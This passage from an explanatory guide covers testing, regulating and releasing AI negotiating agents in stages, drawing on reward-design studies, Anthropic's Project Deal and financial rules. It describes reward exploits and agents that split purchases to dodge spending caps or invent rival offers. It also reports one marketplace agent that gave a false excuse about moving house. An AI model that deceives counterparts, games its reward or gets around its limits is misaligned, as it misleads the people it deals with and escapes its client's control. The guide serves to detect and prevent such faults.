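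The policy needs a separate test under scarcity because results from a balanced market may not hold there, as the freight tournament showed. The developer should vary the number of rivals on both sides and record earnings as well as deals.

The last test uses negotiations that have already been run. A program can compare each stated limit with the real one, add up the client's gain in dollars and count the deals in which the counterpart exceeded its own limit. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts and the highest-scoring ones, where any exploit of the reward is most likely to appear.

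Changing one condition at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. The developer should then combine several changes, because in a real market prices can rise in the same week that new sellers and more rivals arrive.

### Rewards tuned to one training setup

A developer who finds a fault will usually adjust the reward, retrain and test again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had used this kind of trial and error to design their most recent reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by the same researchers, examines the consequences.

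Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets hungry again after every step unless it eats, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried nine values for each number and discarded the obviously wrong rewards, which left 5,196.

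For each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents in each of several setups and ranked the rewards by the agents' performance on the real task. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Setups compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
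| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Six pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, the two setups put two rewards in the same order only about 53.5 percent of the time. The comparison of algorithms used 107 rewards, which is enough to rule out close agreement between the rankings but not enough to establish that they were unrelated.

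Agents trained on one reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had picked this example because the difference was so large, so they ran it another 30 times. The midpoints of the new intervals were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference remained but was only about half as large, as expected from the optimizer's curse.

The rankings are based on performance throughout training, so a reward that teaches the right behaviour slowly gets a low rank. The experiment therefore shows that the setup affects how quickly and reliably agents learn from a reward. The final policies may differ less than the rankings suggest.

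In a separate study, 30 practitioners each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried 4.1 rewards on average. Booth and colleagues could assess the results of 22 participants and judged that 15 had overfitted their reward, meaning that they had discarded a reward that beat their final choice by at least 20,000 steps under at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is loose, because 20,000 is only 2 percent of the maximum and someone who tried five rewards had twelve chances to meet it. But some of the mistakes were severe. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

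The study's other finding holds for any choice of algorithm. The best policy was the intended one for 25 of the 30 submitted rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One of the faulty rewards gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so its best policy was to keep drinking forever. Most participants had rated how good each state was by itself and hadn't considered how the points would add up over 200 steps. Giving a negotiating agent points for every polite message would have the same fault.

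Booth and colleagues tested only one task, a grid world that is much simpler than a negotiation. But the behavior a bargaining reward produces can also depend on the training setup. Suppose a buying agent can gain $20 now or $30 by holding out for three more rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later gain is worth about $29.10 to the agent, so it waits. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth about $15.40, so the agent settles now. A developer who changes the discount factor, learning rate, algorithm or base model should therefore repeat the tests, even if the reward hasn't changed.

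### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the agent completes 400 no-gains negotiations without breaking its limit. If its true violation rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.75 percent. The test therefore rules out higher rates with 95 percent confidence, but an agent at that rate would break its limit about 750 times in 100,000 such negotiations. With no violations in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

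| Test result | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 violation in 400 | 1.2% |
| None in 400 | 0.75% |
| None in 3,000 | 0.10% |
| None in 30,000 | 0.01% |

These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the negotiations the agent will face later. If the 400 trials cover 40 products with ten negotiations each, and violations depend entirely on the product, the test amounts to only 40 independent cases. The upper limit on the share of products that cause violations is then about 7 percent.

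A negotiator's average test result can miss a fault that is rare but expensive. An agent that gains $20 in 999 out of 1,000 purchases and loses $30,000 in the other loses about $10 per purchase on average. A test of 400 purchases has a 67 percent chance of missing the large loss and showing an average gain of $20. The developer can look for such faults by testing unusual cases, such as a seller who quotes the price per item but sells only by the crate. This can prove that a fault exists, but it can't measure how often the fault would occur in practice.

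Running many tests makes a false positive more likely. If a new agent is exactly as good as the old one and the developer compares them on 20 independent measures, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Dividing that level by the number of comparisons, to 0.25 percent, reduces the chance to about 5 percent. The same correction also weakens the evidence from tests that find no violations. If the agent shows none of 20 kinds of violation in 400 trials, the upper limit on the rate of each kind is about 1.5 percent when the limits must hold for all 20 at once.

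A strict correction also makes real faults harder to detect. If a test flags a serious violation only before the correction is applied, running new trials is safer than dismissing the result as chance.

A test set loses its value when a developer uses it repeatedly to improve the agent. An agent that commits a violation in 1 percent of trials has a 1.8 percent chance of completing 400 trials without one. But if the developer tests 20 versions that all have this violation rate and their failures are independent, there is a 30 percent chance that at least one will complete its trials without a violation. Releasing that version would be the same mistake as trusting the best of many backtests. The developer may also adjust the reward until the agent handles the products it failed on, without fixing the underlying fault.

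To avoid this, the developer can use one set of scenarios for tuning and leave another unused until the final test. If the agent fails that test and the developer changes it in response, the next final test needs new scenarios. A simulator can generate these easily, but new people to negotiate with the agent are harder to find. The old scenarios remain useful for checking that a known fault hasn't returned.

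### Whether satisfied users are evidence

A developer could also let people try the agent and ask whether they were satisfied. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that their answers may be a poor measure of how well the agent bargained. In December 2025, the company set up a marketplace for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then agents negotiated for them without checking back with them.

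Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals led to actual exchanges of goods worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which market was real or which model represented them.

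| Measure | Advantage of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 is substantial. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Prices are better evidence of bargaining skill than the number of deals, which includes purchases like the snowboard one agent bought its user that was identical to one he already owned. Anthropic notes that the price estimates could overstate the model's effect if Opus agents found better opportunities.

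People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus market and 11 preferred those from the Haiku market. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate preference, since a significant result required at least 20 of the 28 to choose the same model. The experiment shows that many people failed to identify the better agent, but it does not establish that satisfaction is unrelated to results.

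The fairness ratings are even less informative. They averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 is fair. A deal that is unfair to the buyer and one that is equally unfair to the seller would also average 4.

Participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them. An ordinary client sees only one result, so a poor price would be even harder to recognize. Testers can give the same task to two agents, as the experiment did, and compare the prices. They should also compare any settings the client can change. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After accounting for those, Anthropic found no significant benefit from the instruction.

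Another fault in the marketplace was an agent's false excuse, which neither price nor satisfaction would reveal. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, the agent apologized for its late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human. The excuse did no apparent harm, but a check of the agent's statements should still flag it.

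### What the rules require of trading algorithms

Financial regulators already require some firms to test automated agents before using them. In the EU, investment firms that trade by algorithm have to follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Before deploying or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm has to:

- establish methods for developing and testing it
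- check that it works correctly with the trading venue's systems
- test its behaviour in an environment separate from live trading
- have a person chosen by senior management authorize its release
- set limits on its orders, its positions, and the number of instruments and venues it trades

The testing methods must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. Firms must also run a yearly stress test with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This tests whether their systems can handle the load but doesn't show whether a strategy would survive a crash.

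RTS 6 took effect before most of the agents described here existed. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, acknowledges in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that RTS 6 doesn't specifically address AI. The briefing, which isn't binding, says that retraining a machine learning component is a reason to consider testing again. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

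In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that validation generally happens before a model's first use. If a bank needs the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. It could cover a conventional statistical trading model, but not a negotiator built on a language model. The OCC, which supervises national banks, says that regulators plan to request information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

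Neither document requires a firm to check whether a training reward matches what the client wants. RTS 6 comes close because it prohibits unintended behaviour, so the firm must have some idea of what it intends. But it bases its testing requirements on an algorithm's potential effect on orderly markets. The crash insurer described earlier could meet those requirements, because until the crash it can trade in an orderly way, stay within its limits and do exactly what its designers expected.

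The US guidance focuses more on purpose. It recommends starting development with a clear statement of purpose, comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and having independent experts challenge the model's assumptions. A bank that applied these principles to a trading agent might question a reward based on market history that doesn't include a crash. However, the guidance doesn't mention training rewards, and it excludes the agents whose rewards most need to be questioned.

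### Releasing the agent in stages

Even an agent that passes every test may have rare faults, so its first real negotiations should put little at risk. In the first stage, the agent can negotiate with real counterparts but can't commit the client. It has to tell counterparts that a person must approve any deal, and the developer records how often that person refuses. Anthropic's marketplace didn't have this approval step, and the company says its setup doesn't reflect how agents should be deployed in the real world.

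The reviewer's refusals are useful evidence only if the reviewer reads each deal carefully, and a person may stop doing so after approving 200 good ones. The developer can check this by occasionally inserting a deal that breaks the client's limit and seeing whether the reviewer refuses it. Approval also comes too late to prevent false claims or threats made earlier in the conversation, so someone has to review those separately.

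In the second stage, the agent can commit the client's money within limits that a separate program enforces. With a cap of $100 per purchase and ten purchases a day, it can spend at most $7,000 before a weekly review. The limit on the total matters as much as the cap on each purchase, because an agent could get around the cap by splitting a $300 purchase into three. For trading algorithms, ESMA likewise expects firms to apply limits both to a whole order and to the smaller orders that make it up. An agent that sells also needs minimum prices, since a spending cap doesn't stop it from giving goods away.

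The developer should decide before launch what would lead to withdrawing the agent, because it is tempting to explain away failures afterward. Suppose the client accepts violations in 0.5 percent of negotiations, and the developer plans to withdraw the agent if it commits ten violations in its first 1,000. An agent with the accepted rate has about a 3 percent chance of reaching ten, while an agent with a 2 percent rate has a more than 99 percent chance. A single serious violation, such as inventing a rival offer, could be enough for withdrawal.

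Falling profits are harder to interpret because the market may have changed. To check, the developer can keep assigning a random tenth of negotiations to a person or an older agent. If profits fall in those negotiations as well as the new agent's, the market is the likely cause. If only the new agent's profits fall, it probably has a fault or counterparts have learned to exploit it. A retrained agent should go through testing again from the first stage.

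Withdrawing an agent also has to include cancelling its open offers. RTS 6 requires trading firms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, and a negotiating agent needs a similar control. If a buyer's agent offers $95 to three bicycle sellers and then stops replying, all three could still accept.
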